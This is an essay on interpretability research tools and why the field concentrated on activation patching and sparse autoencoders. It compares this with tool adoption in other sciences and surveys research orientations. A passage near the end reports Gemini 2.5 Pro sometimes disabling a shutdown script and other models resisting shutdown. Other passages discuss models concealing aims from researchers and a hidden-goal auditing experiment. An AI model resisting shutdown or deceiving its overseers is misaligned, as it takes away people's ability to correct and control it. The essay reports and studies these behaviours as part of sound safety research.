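If four methods each have a quarter of the papers, H is 0.25. If one method has 70% and the other three have 10% each, H is 0.52. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally popular methods that would produce the same concentration. That number is 4 in the first case and about 1.9 in the second. If H has risen since 2022, the field has narrowed, but finding out why would also require knowing when each method and each tool became available.

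### Which came first

Both methods are older than the libraries that made them easy to use.

| | Activation patching | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Early forms | 2020, causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction | 2018, sparse sentence representations |
| Influential papers | 2022, Meng and colleagues on facts in GPT-2 XL | Autumn 2023, Anthropic and a separate group |
| Open library | 2022, TransformerLens | April 2024, SAELens |

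*Unboxing the Black Box* dates the first use of causal mediation analysis on GPT-2 to 2020. In this analysis, also called activation patching, a researcher changes a word in the prompt and measures how much of the change in the output passes through one component.

Research on causal abstraction, which the same survey also dates to 2020, tests specific hypotheses with a similar swap called an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. She runs it on 4, 5 and 6, which sum to 15, but replaces the activation she thinks holds the first sum with its value from a run on 1, 2 and 3. If she's right, the network should answer 9, because 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. An answer of 9 is much stronger evidence than just any change in the output, because she predicted the exact number.

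TransformerLens's demo credits activation patching to Kevin Meng and David Bau, whose 2022 paper on facts in GPT-2 XL brought the method wide attention. It also credits Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah of Anthropic with building Garcon, the private tool Nanda had used there. TransformerLens's hook points copy a Garcon feature called ProbePoints. So the open library gave outsiders an already published academic method through an interface first built at a private laboratory.

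Lamsiyah and colleagues name sparse sentence representations from 2018 as a precedent for SAEs, followed by the 2023 papers that applied SAEs to transformers. Bloom released SAELens about six months after those papers, so its release can't explain why people first became interested in SAEs, though it may explain how many of them went on to use the method.

These two influences are hard to separate by timing alone. A paper that appeared in the summer of 2024 could have grown out of the 2023 papers, the new library or both. Gemma Scope also came out that summer, and a few months earlier Anthropic had let the public talk to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one SAE feature. Any of these could have prompted a student to start working with SAEs that year. The timing is slightly more informative for patching, because researchers had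 at least two years to take it up before TransformerLens made it easy. If a count of patching papers from 2020 to 2023 showed a sharp rise only after the library's release, that would support the view that a lack of easy-to-use software had held the method back.

Causal abstraction may be evidence against the view that the libraries caused the concentration, because it has convenient software but few users. Wu and colleagues built pyvene partly to make interchange interventions, which causal abstraction uses, easy to run. They released it in March 2024, a few weeks before SAELens. A year later it had far fewer downloads than SAELens, and Shallow Review found only 3 papers on causal abstraction in 2025, against 44 on sparse coding. This suggests that good software isn't enough to make a method popular, but it isn't a clean test. Causal abstraction requires researchers to propose an algorithm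 before they begin, which is harder than loading a dictionary, however good the software is. Many of its users also work at universities, in areas that Shallow Review, a catalogue of AI safety research, may not cover.

### Laboratories with their own tools

Researchers at the large AI companies don't need the open libraries, so they can serve as a rough comparison group. If TransformerLens and SAELens were the main reason researchers chose patching and SAEs, people with their own tools should have chosen a wider range of methods.

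The open libraries weren't the root cause of the concentration on SAEs. The best evidence is that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all invested in the method, though each could have paid engineers to build whatever tools it wanted. Anthropic's researchers, who had Garcon, published one of the two 2023 papers that started the boom. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and released Gemma Scope. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scaled up SAEs and developed the TopK design.

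The comparison is limited, however, because the three groups did not choose independently. *Towards Monosemanticity* drew many other researchers to SAEs. Nanda worked at Anthropic before he created TransformerLens, and he went on to lead DeepMind's interpretability team. The laboratories are few and in close contact, so they may have agreed only because they read the same papers and hired from the same circle.

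The laboratories' tools also resembled the open ones. Garcon and TransformerLens both make it easy to study what a model computes on a particular text, and both leave the researcher more work to do when studying the weights. Comparing Anthropic with outside researchers therefore can't show whether this type of tool steers people towards methods based on activations, because both groups had one. A better comparison group would be researchers who started with the weights. According to agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a group led by Lee Sharkey gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and turned to weight decomposition, which breaks down a model's weights into parts instead of its activations. They switched because they had changed their minds about how models represent concepts, not because better software had appeared.

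The open libraries could still have spread the method. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability research needs relatively little computing power because researchers don't have to train language models. An SAE takes a lot of computing power to train, but it needs training only once, and researchers can then use it many times with little computing power. Outsiders need an easy way to load and run the SAE to benefit from this, and SAELens provides one. Companies with private tools could train SAEs without SAELens, but a student with one GPU would have had a much harder time using SAEs without it.

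Downloads of SAELens also kept growing after DeepMind's team deprioritised fundamental SAE research in 2025. They rose from 16,800 a month that April to about 79,000 a month a year later (based on a weekly figure of 18,241), nearly five times as many. Downloads are an unreliable measure of use, and the field itself was growing, so the number of users may have risen much less. But it's plausible that a free, well-maintained library keeps a method in use after some of its most prominent supporters have become more sceptical, because thousands of existing notebooks, courses and dictionaries still work.

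### The influence of prominent researchers

Another explanation for the SAE boom is that well-known people promoted SAEs. In a post, the interpretability researcher agarriga attributes much of the boom to Nanda's charisma and the "sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". The post also mentions the Golden Gate version of Claude, which vividly showed the public what an SAE feature could do. agarriga didn't follow the excitement at its peak in 2024 and worked on small recurrent networks, so this is an informed observer's impression, and the post includes no count of who took up SAEs or why.

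Nanda told Wiblin that he takes on about eight new researchers every six months through MATS, which is about 16 a year, or 8% of a field of 200 people. If most of them worked on SAEs for a year or two and then taught others, a single mentor could plausibly cause a noticeable change in what the field does. Nanda also thinks that interpretability attracts more people than it should because it has better teaching materials than newer areas of AI safety. He wrote or inspired much of that material.

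This makes it almost impossible to separate Nanda's influence from his library's. Someone who watched one of his videos and then learned patching from one of his notebooks, using his library, couldn't say which of them had persuaded her. In the interview, Nanda also blames "historical reasons" for the field's fixation on one level of abstraction, at which researchers break a model into components such as neurons or SAE features and hope that understanding these will explain the whole model. He built his tools for people who already thought this way.

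If people worked on SAEs mainly because of Nanda's reputation, that work should have declined when he, a prominent supporter, changed his mind. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 talk, he set out to assess how well SAEs work and what their biggest problems are, and in 2025 his team published its negative results. Work on SAEs doesn't seem to have declined quickly, since the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed include many from 2025 and 2026. But research takes a year or more to appear, and Nanda still recommends SAEs for some purposes, so he hasn't given his followers a clear reason to stop.

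A field can move away from a method that is easy to use. Training a probe takes very little software, yet Graichen and colleagues found that the number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique. They suggest that growing awareness of the method's limits may explain the decline. BERT-like models were also going out of fashion, and the total number of grammar papers peaked in 2022, so the critique can't explain the whole decline.

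### Cheaper tools in other sciences

Interpretability has no controlled study of how a tool affects which questions researchers choose, but economists have studied this in other fields. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) looked at mice genetically engineered for research. The chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two important technologies. One produced mice that were prone to cancer, and the other, called Cre-lox, let researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that made both much easier for academics to use.

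Murray and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing citations to the papers that had introduced these mice with citations to papers on other engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. Suppose citations to the affected papers rise from 10 to 14 a year, while citations to the others rise from 10 to 11. The affected papers would probably have gained 1 citation a year anyway, so the estimated effect of the agreements is 3 citations a year. In the real data, follow-on research increased significantly once access became easier. Much of the increase came from researchers exploring new directions, so easier access made the research more varied.

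Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, studied the Microsoft Kinect, a motion sensor for video games that went on sale in November 2010. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to an ordinary computer, which gave researchers a cheap way to track people's movements. Hardly anyone in research could have planned for this, so later changes in what researchers did are more likely to be effects of the device. Furman and Teodoridis measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work, using software that infers a paper's topics from its words. Researchers produced more papers, and their topics became more diverse and further from their earlier work. The effect was stronger among people who had never worked on motion sensing.

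Evidence from drug research is less encouraging. In *Too Many Roads Not Taken* (2011), Aled Edwards and colleagues reported that about three-quarters of protein research still focused on the 10% of proteins that scientists knew about before they mapped the human genome. They linked this to the supply of chemical probes, small molecules that bind to a particular protein and let a researcher switch it on or off. Among nuclear receptors, a family of proteins that respond to hormones and other signals, the ones with good probes attracted a lot of research and the ones without attracted very little. This is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way, because chemists have more reason to make a probe for a protein that people already want to study.

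These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The mouse study followed research that built on particular mice and found that it became more varied. It couldn't show whether scientists had given up other animals to work on those mice. Edwards and colleagues looked across a whole set of possible subjects and found that researchers gathered around the ones with tools. A tool can attract newcomers who use it in many ways while subjects without tools remain neglected.

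SAEs may be having an effect similar to that of the mice and the Kinect. The studies Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed cover multilingual processing, document retrieval, reasoning, text classification and speech, a wide range for a method that researchers first applied to transformers in 2023. But a published dictionary covers only one place in one model, much as a chemical probe works on one protein, so researchers may also be crowding around the models that have dictionaries.

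Gemma Scope would allow a test of this with the same design as the mouse study. Google DeepMind published SAEs for every layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model but for only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. Someone could count the SAE papers on each model and compare them with the probing papers on each, since probes need no published dictionary. Suppose there are 40 SAE papers on the smaller model and 5 on the larger, a ratio of 8 to 1, while the ratio for probing papers is only 3 to 1. The 3 to 1 would be explained by the smaller model taking less compute to run, and the rest of the difference would be a rough estimate of the dictionaries' effect. The release of TransformerLens 3.0 in April 2026 allows another test, because it added support for many architectures at the same time. If library support drives research, patching papers on those architectures should increase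 faster over the next two years than papers on them that use other methods.

### The hardware lottery and tools that become theories

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea sometimes succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the basic training method decades before it succeeded, but ordinary processors ran it too slowly, and many people concluded that neural networks didn't work. The method succeeded once researchers began to use graphics chips, which were developed for video games but happened to be good at the same kind of arithmetic.

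If Hooker's argument holds for interpretability, some good methods look bad or receive no attention because they don't fit the common libraries. Methods that analyse weights directly and methods for long passages of generated text are obvious candidates. Such methods should also improve quickly once someone builds suitable tools. Attribution graphs fit this prediction fairly well, since they spread to other fields within months of Anthropic's open release, though Anthropic's papers had already made the idea famous.

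The lottery should be weaker for software than for chips. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars designing a new chip, so an idea that needs one can wait for decades. A small grant paid for two months of work on the TransformerLens wrapper, and researchers who wanted to study Mamba had a suitable library before TransformerLens supported Mamba. If a method is clearly promising, someone can usually afford to write the software. The ideas most likely to lose are those that look promising only after many people have tried them, because few people will write a library for an idea that hasn't shown results.

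In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued for a different effect, in which scientists turn the tools they use every day into theories of what they study. Experimental psychologists adopted statistical tests as their standard way of analysing data in the 1940s and 1950s. Soon afterwards, some began to describe the mind as a statistician. Harold Kelley, for example, proposed that people work out the causes of someone's behaviour much as a researcher does with analysis of variance, a test that splits the variation in data between possible causes. Gigerenzer thought psychologists found such theories convincing partly because they already used the tools.

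Gigerenzer's account predicts that people who spend their days patching components will come to think that models consist of circuits, and that people who train SAEs will come to think that models compute with sparse lists of features. At least for SAEs, the chronology doesn't support this as an explanation of where the ideas came from, because researchers at Anthropic set out the superposition hypothesis in detail in 2022, the year before the papers that made SAEs popular. The account may better explain why newcomers accept the hypothesis, since they often learn it in the same exercises that teach them to train an SAE.

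More recent work on SAEs partly contradicts him, because researchers have started to change the theory while keeping the tool. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe SAEs designed to find groups of directions or curved surfaces instead of single directions, and others that arrange features in a hierarchy or build in the assumption that features change smoothly over a text. agarriga suggests that SAEs might work much better if someone found a more accurate account of how models represent concepts. These researchers don't take for granted that models are made of the features an ordinary SAE produces, but they still assume that the way to understand a model is to train a dictionary on its activations. Results from a better dictionary can't show whether that assumption is right.

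## What a common toolset buys and what it leaves unasked

Interpretability researchers would lose a great deal if they stopped sharing software. The best arguments for and against shared tools both start from the fact that hundreds of people run the same code.

### What everyone gains

A student who uses TransformerLens doesn't have to write her own code to load a model, find its attention heads and save their outputs. Making it easier to get started also brings in people who check results. Miller and colleagues could show how much the John and Mary circuit's score depends on the ablation method because the model was public and they could rebuild the circuit on it.

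Shared names make claims more exact. "The activations at layer 5" could mean the residual stream before the layer, the residual stream after it, or only what the layer adds. `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` means only the first, and a reader can use that name to load the activations.

People also find bugs sooner in shared code. If each user has a 1% chance of noticing a particular bug in any month, the chance that somebody notices it in the first month is about 5% with 5 users and about 95% with 300. Someone found the epsilon problem in roughly this way, when they loaded an unusual fine-tuned model that the developers had probably never tried.

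### What everyone risks

A bug in a library with 300 users affects all of them until somebody notices it. Crashes and strange numbers attract attention, but a misleading method produces results that look normal, and more users only add more of them. If two laboratories use unrelated methods that each give the wrong answer to one question in ten, both will be wrong on about one question in a hundred. If they use the same method and its assumptions cause the errors, both may be wrong on one question in ten, and their agreement will look like a replication.

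The other risk is that researchers favor questions that suit the existing tools. This may be a sensible choice for each of them, because in three months a researcher can finish a patching study, whereas a question without tools may leave her with half-written software and no result. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody writes the software that the other questions need.

### The streetlight debate

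Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, apply the streetlight charge to interpretability as a whole. They say the field attracts people because its results make it easy for researchers to show others that they have done real work. They doubt that anyone could follow all the thoughts of a system much more intelligent than people, and they think too few researchers work on how to align such a system. The harshest critics want newcomers to hear that popular, well-funded and tractable safety research is bound to be streetlighting. They also object that researchers look inside models for concepts people already have, and would miss a way of thinking that is new to people.

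Some critics suspect that AI companies favour interpretability because it helps them build more capable models. Defenders answer that people can prefer the field without any bad motive, because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while much other alignment work offers neither and wears people down. This is plausible, but the defenders concede most of the criticism, since they explain why researchers choose interpretability without showing that it can answer the important questions about alignment.

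Defenders also argue that tractable work builds skills for harder problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says that its members' experience with model internals and with testing hypotheses about puzzling behaviour transfers well to safety problems outside traditional interpretability. Its main example is the steering vector from the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which required experience with activations but little understanding of the model as a whole. However, a researcher who moved from interpretability to studying models' behaviour said the field had taught them good scientific habits but little practical knowledge of how to train or evaluate language models.

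Another reply is that people can build new tools when the shared libraries don't suit a question. The field is small, so a question may be untouched only because nobody has got to it yet. Critics answer that there may be no convenient tool for the questions that matter most. Both can be right, and the only way to find out whether a given question allows such a tool is to try to build one.

The libraries don't explain the broad criticism, because interpretability would be more tractable than most alignment theory whatever software researchers used. They are relevant to a narrower criticism from within the field. Google DeepMind's team says that most existing techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long reasoning.

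### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues divide interpretability into six orientations, or research programmes with different goals. They also rate how well each scales to large models and how well it would hold up against a model that tries to deceive researchers.

| Orientation | Aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety results without full understanding | High | Medium |
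| Ambitious | A complete account of how a model computes | Low | High |
| Developmental | An explanation of how mechanisms form in training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Prediction and control of behaviour through training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Analysis by software at large scale | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and the "high" for ambitious work refers to an understanding nobody has yet achieved for a large model. Barez and colleagues name circuit discovery or SAEs as primary tools for only two of the six, the ambitious and the automated. The other four rely on tools such as steering vectors, probes, mathematical measures of training, and models trained to report on themselves. So a newcomer who learns only patching and SAEs has learned the main tools of a third of the field as Barez and colleagues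 describe it.

Three kinds of question illustrate what the common toolset leaves out. Questions about weights belong mostly to ambitious interpretability, those about training belong to the developmental and across-time programmes, and those about long reasoning belong mostly to pragmatic interpretability, with some introspective work.

### What the weights compute

A trained model's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so a researcher who understood them could predict what the model would do on prompts nobody has tried. Activations change with every prompt, and methods that study them address a different question, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) phrases as "what fired and what did it do?" for a given input.

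Transcoders help a little, because the connections between their features are the same on every prompt. But a transcoder is a different kind of function from the MLP it replaces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that this makes it hard to relate its features to the model's own weights, and so to make precise edits. The model's own components aren't a natural alternative either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that single attention heads, like single neurons, respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span layers. Libraries name hook points for heads and layers, but not for a computation that three heads share.

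Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, split the weights themselves. Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of a matrix measures how much of one direction, v, an incoming activation contains, and writes that amount of another direction, u. For example, a matrix might have two pieces, with v₁ = (1, 0), u₁ = (0, 3), v₂ = (0, 1) and u₂ = (2, 0). On the activation (4, 0), the first piece writes (0, 12) and the second writes nothing, so deleting the second piece wouldn't change the result. On (0, 5), only the second piece matters. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

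Training pushes the pieces towards four properties. They should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the model should need as few as possible on any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, should also leave the output unchanged.

The last requirement is the strictest. Suppose two pieces thought to be unneeded add 5 and −5 to a logit. Removing both changes nothing, so a proposed circuit would pass a test that removes everything outside it. Removing only one moves the logit by 5. Ten such pieces can be kept or fully removed in 1,024 combinations, and if only one combination damages the output, a random test will usually miss it. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the most damaging removals during training.

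In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that this search mattered for finding which pieces really caused an output. They think this casts doubt on the subnetworks that most earlier methods found, because those methods tested random removals or looked for the largest set they could remove without changing the output. If they are right, many published circuits share an error that repeating the same tests would not have revealed. Because they have an interest in their own method, other groups need to check this on well-understood circuits.

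The approach has improved quickly. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called the leading earlier version impractical because it needed too much compute and was sensitive to its settings, but their replacement still handled only small models. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors). The resulting pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features, with less feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones. Two pieces captured attention to the previous token, one in each of the two matrices that determine where a layer attends. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

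The model is still smaller than GPT-2 Small, and the researchers' claim that the method is more or less ready for models people care about is a prediction. A commenter on their announcement worried that the method looks for computations that matter on only a few tokens, whereas a circuit for scheming might be active on a large share. The researchers replied that their two previous-token pieces are active on nearly every token, but conceded that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if every token used all of them.

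Bushnaq and colleagues released their code, so others can now ask questions about weights without first inventing a method. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an account of a hackathon project, describes fine-tuning the same 67-million-parameter model by adjusting selected pieces. Results improved immediately when the author switched to the one piece whose description mentioned only German. This is one informal case, but it shows how a published decomposition could spread a method, much as Gemma Scope spread the use of SAEs.

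### How mechanisms form in training

A patching study describes one finished model, so a researcher can't use it to learn when a circuit appeared, which training data produced it, or whether a different training order would have prevented it. To answer these questions, she needs checkpoints, copies of the model that its developers saved during training.

Barez and colleagues describe two programmes that study training. The first, developmental interpretability, tries to explain how mechanisms emerge, often by looking for sudden changes. One of its tools, the local learning coefficient, measures a model's effective complexity. Two models can predict equally well and still differ on this measure, which suggests that they solve the task in different ways. The second programme, interpretability across time, aims at prediction and control. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which activations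 measured before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the model was afterwards, and another in which internal features sometimes revealed emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that follows narrow training) before behavioural tests did.

Activation tools can be applied to checkpoints, but the work grows with the number of checkpoints. The John and Mary sweep takes 206 runs on one model, so repeating it on 100 checkpoints takes 20,600, which is still feasible for GPT-2 Small. Using one SAE per layer for 12 layers would require 1,200 SAEs across those checkpoints. Barez and colleagues also list instability between training runs among the failures of SAEs. Feature 4,000 in one dictionary may therefore not correspond to anything in the next, and a researcher would have to match features across dictionaries before she could say that one had changed.

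For large models, checkpoints and records of the training process are scarcer than software. Barez and colleagues write that these remain difficult to obtain, and outsiders can't reconstruct them from the finished weights. Even with better software, outsiders depend on developers to save and publish them.

Other researchers use a model's internals to change what it learns. In a project that Google DeepMind's team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they found that they could remove the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning, which also worked against emergent misalignment. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* sets out a larger plan to steer training with interpretability, but it is a company's statement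 of its aims and offers no proof that the plan will work.

### Long reasoning and agents

Modern models often write pages of reasoning before they answer, and agents act over many steps. Long answers are hard to align and score, and random sampling makes patching harder still. A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can differ even without a patch. The random choice also breaks the chain of gradients that attribution methods need.

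Some researchers have found ways around this. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also under the Google DeepMind team's supervision, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. For each token of the reasoning model's text, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using a standard quantity called KL divergence:

divergence = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

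Here p is a token's probability in one model and q its probability in the other. With only two possible tokens, the divergence is about 1.6 if the first model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.01. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.88, it is about 0.002.

The base and reasoning models mostly agreed. They differed most at the start of sentences where the reasoning model went back to reconsider, such as those beginning "Wait". Once "Wait" was in place, the base model could continue the sentence fairly well. Venhoff and Arcuschin then let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, which they triggered with a steering vector. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that reasoning training teaches a model when to reconsider more than how. They tested their explanation by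 building this combined system, and they needed no circuit or dictionary to do it.

Often researchers don't need activations at all. Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through maths problems in a terminal. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

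Written reasoning can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may give a plausible account that doesn't match its internal computation, or may conceal its aims. They propose checking such reports with interventions. If a model claims to have relied on a fact, patching in a different fact should change its answer. Patching would then test one claim about a long text, which is easier than searching the whole text for a cause.

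### Start from a task, or aim for full understanding

Researchers disagree about what to do about these gaps. Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, find a proxy task that tracks it, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's reasoning. The team advises those who follow their curiosity instead to stop after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and look for a task that would confirm what they found.

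The team gives three main reasons. Capable models now show behaviours, such as awareness of being tested, that researchers could previously only speculate about. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far off, because self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret and dictionary errors show no sign of disappearing. Researchers can also easily fool themselves without an outside check. Nanda adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field had become attached to narrow goals, such as understanding a model so fully that nobody could doubt it was honest.

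Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defends full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the choice to two ways of debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess at the cause, or use a debugger, which shows the program's full state and often reveals that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to look very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

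Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback, since researchers can already measure how faithful a circuit is. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so the field has to start with weaker tests and tighten them. He admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a paper that applies a stricter test to a familiar kind of behaviour won't look more impressive than the previous one.

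His main evidence is a method that trains models to have few active weights. The John and Mary circuit contains over two dozen heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did so in new models trained from scratch to be simple inside. Gao thinks the technique could extend to existing models, but the numbers are weak evidence for comparing explanations of ordinary models.

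One commenter told Gao that no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and that an approximate understanding good enough for particular questions is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach. Another supported him, arguing that developers who train against a simple warning signal may teach the model to hide it, whereas a deeper understanding might let them fix the cause. A critic of the pragmatic post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, so demanding visible benefits steers people away from discoveries. Google DeepMind's team accepts that this may be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. The team still thinks the next researcher should probably move towards practical tests, because so many researchers already follow their curiosity.

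The argument depends partly on how much time remains before powerful AI systems arrive, and the Google DeepMind team says it especially values work that would be useful within two to five years. It also depends on which models a researcher can study. Jack Lindsey's small team at Anthropic often explores freely and looks for a task at the end, but it is among the first to study the internals of new frontier models, where interesting findings are easy to find. A student with GPT-2 Small doesn't have that advantage, and the Google DeepMind team doesn't count tiny models among the settings where open exploration is likely to be productive.

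Neither side recommends that beginners default to patching and SAEs on small models. But the pragmatic rule of trying the simplest method first has a weakness when tools are shared. The team itself says that simplicity depends on context, and that someone who can already generate attribution graphs easily should treat them as a standard method. A library can therefore make a complicated method count as simple by hiding the work. Researchers who follow the rule will then repeat the software's biases, unless they also compare the method with something that needs no library, such as a prompt.

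*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) instead proposes training AI assistants to interpret models. One such assistant learns to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Its first half reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and its second half answers a person's questions using only that list. The training task has a measurable goal, and more compute should improve the assistant. This is a form of automated interpretability, which Barez and colleagues rate low for robustness to deception. They also warn that an automated system can repeat one mistake across everything it analyses. Shared assistants would therefore bring back the problem of shared errors and make those errors harder to inspect.

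### What would widen the choice

NNsight and pyvene come close to presuming no method, and the TransformerLens bridge has made that library less tied to particular models. Generality alone is unlikely to change what people do, though, because a general tool saves a little work on many kinds of experiment while a specialised one saves a lot on one kind. Beginners copy examples, so a maintainer could probably do more for variety by adding a worked example on weights, checkpoints or long transcripts than by adding another layer of flexibility.

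Benchmarks with simple baselines would help where researchers can specify what they are looking for. SAELens could show an ordinary probe's score on a few standard concepts alongside the reconstruction error. Every new user would then see the comparison that researchers took years to make routinely. Researchers would soon start optimizing for any fixed set of concepts, so the maintainers would have to replace it from time to time.

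Discovery is harder to test this way. The closest thing to a benchmark is an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked teams to find it. Google DeepMind's team praises this work but points out that the teams had access to a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some successful approaches amounted to an elaborate text search. A better version would withhold the documents and compare teams using only prompts with teams using internal methods.

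Funding could help most with tools that have no users yet. The sums are small, as the two months of salary for TransformerLens showed, but funders need a way to choose. Download counts favour software that is already popular. Early results are also a poor guide. Parameter decomposition went through at least two versions that worked only on small models before the 2026 one, and a funder who judged the first would have had good reason to stop. A funder could set aside a fixed share for questions that no existing tool serves, and later ask whether people outside the original team had learned something with the new tool. Some of this money would go to ideas that fail, and Barez and colleagues call the division of resources between the orientations an open problem.

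Different questions need different remedies, because some are blocked by missing software and others by data, compute or the method itself.

| Question | What makes it easy or hard now | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the model distinguishes two short prompts? | Easy: named hook points and short example code | Examples that patch in both directions and use several corrupted prompts |
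| Which known concepts are active on this text? | Easy: published dictionaries with searchable labels | Probe scores shown beside the labels |
| What does a dictionary miss? | Hard: the reconstruction error has no labels | Tests with concepts planted in the model, and several dictionary sizes at every layer |
| What do the weights compute on any input? | Hard: hook points give access to activations, and heads and layers are poor units | Published weight decompositions for larger models |
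| How did a mechanism form? | Hard: few checkpoints, and separate dictionaries don't match | Developers who publish checkpoints, and tools that follow one mechanism through them |
| Why did an agent act as it did over a long run? | Hard: patching needs short, matching texts | Tools that resample and edit transcripts, with patching to check specific claims |
| Would a simpler method do as well? | Hard: training dashboards show only reconstruction and sparsity | Default comparisons with prompts, probes and random models |
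| Does a finding hold outside transformers? | Hard: adapters and tests are incomplete | Funding for adapters before users ask for them |
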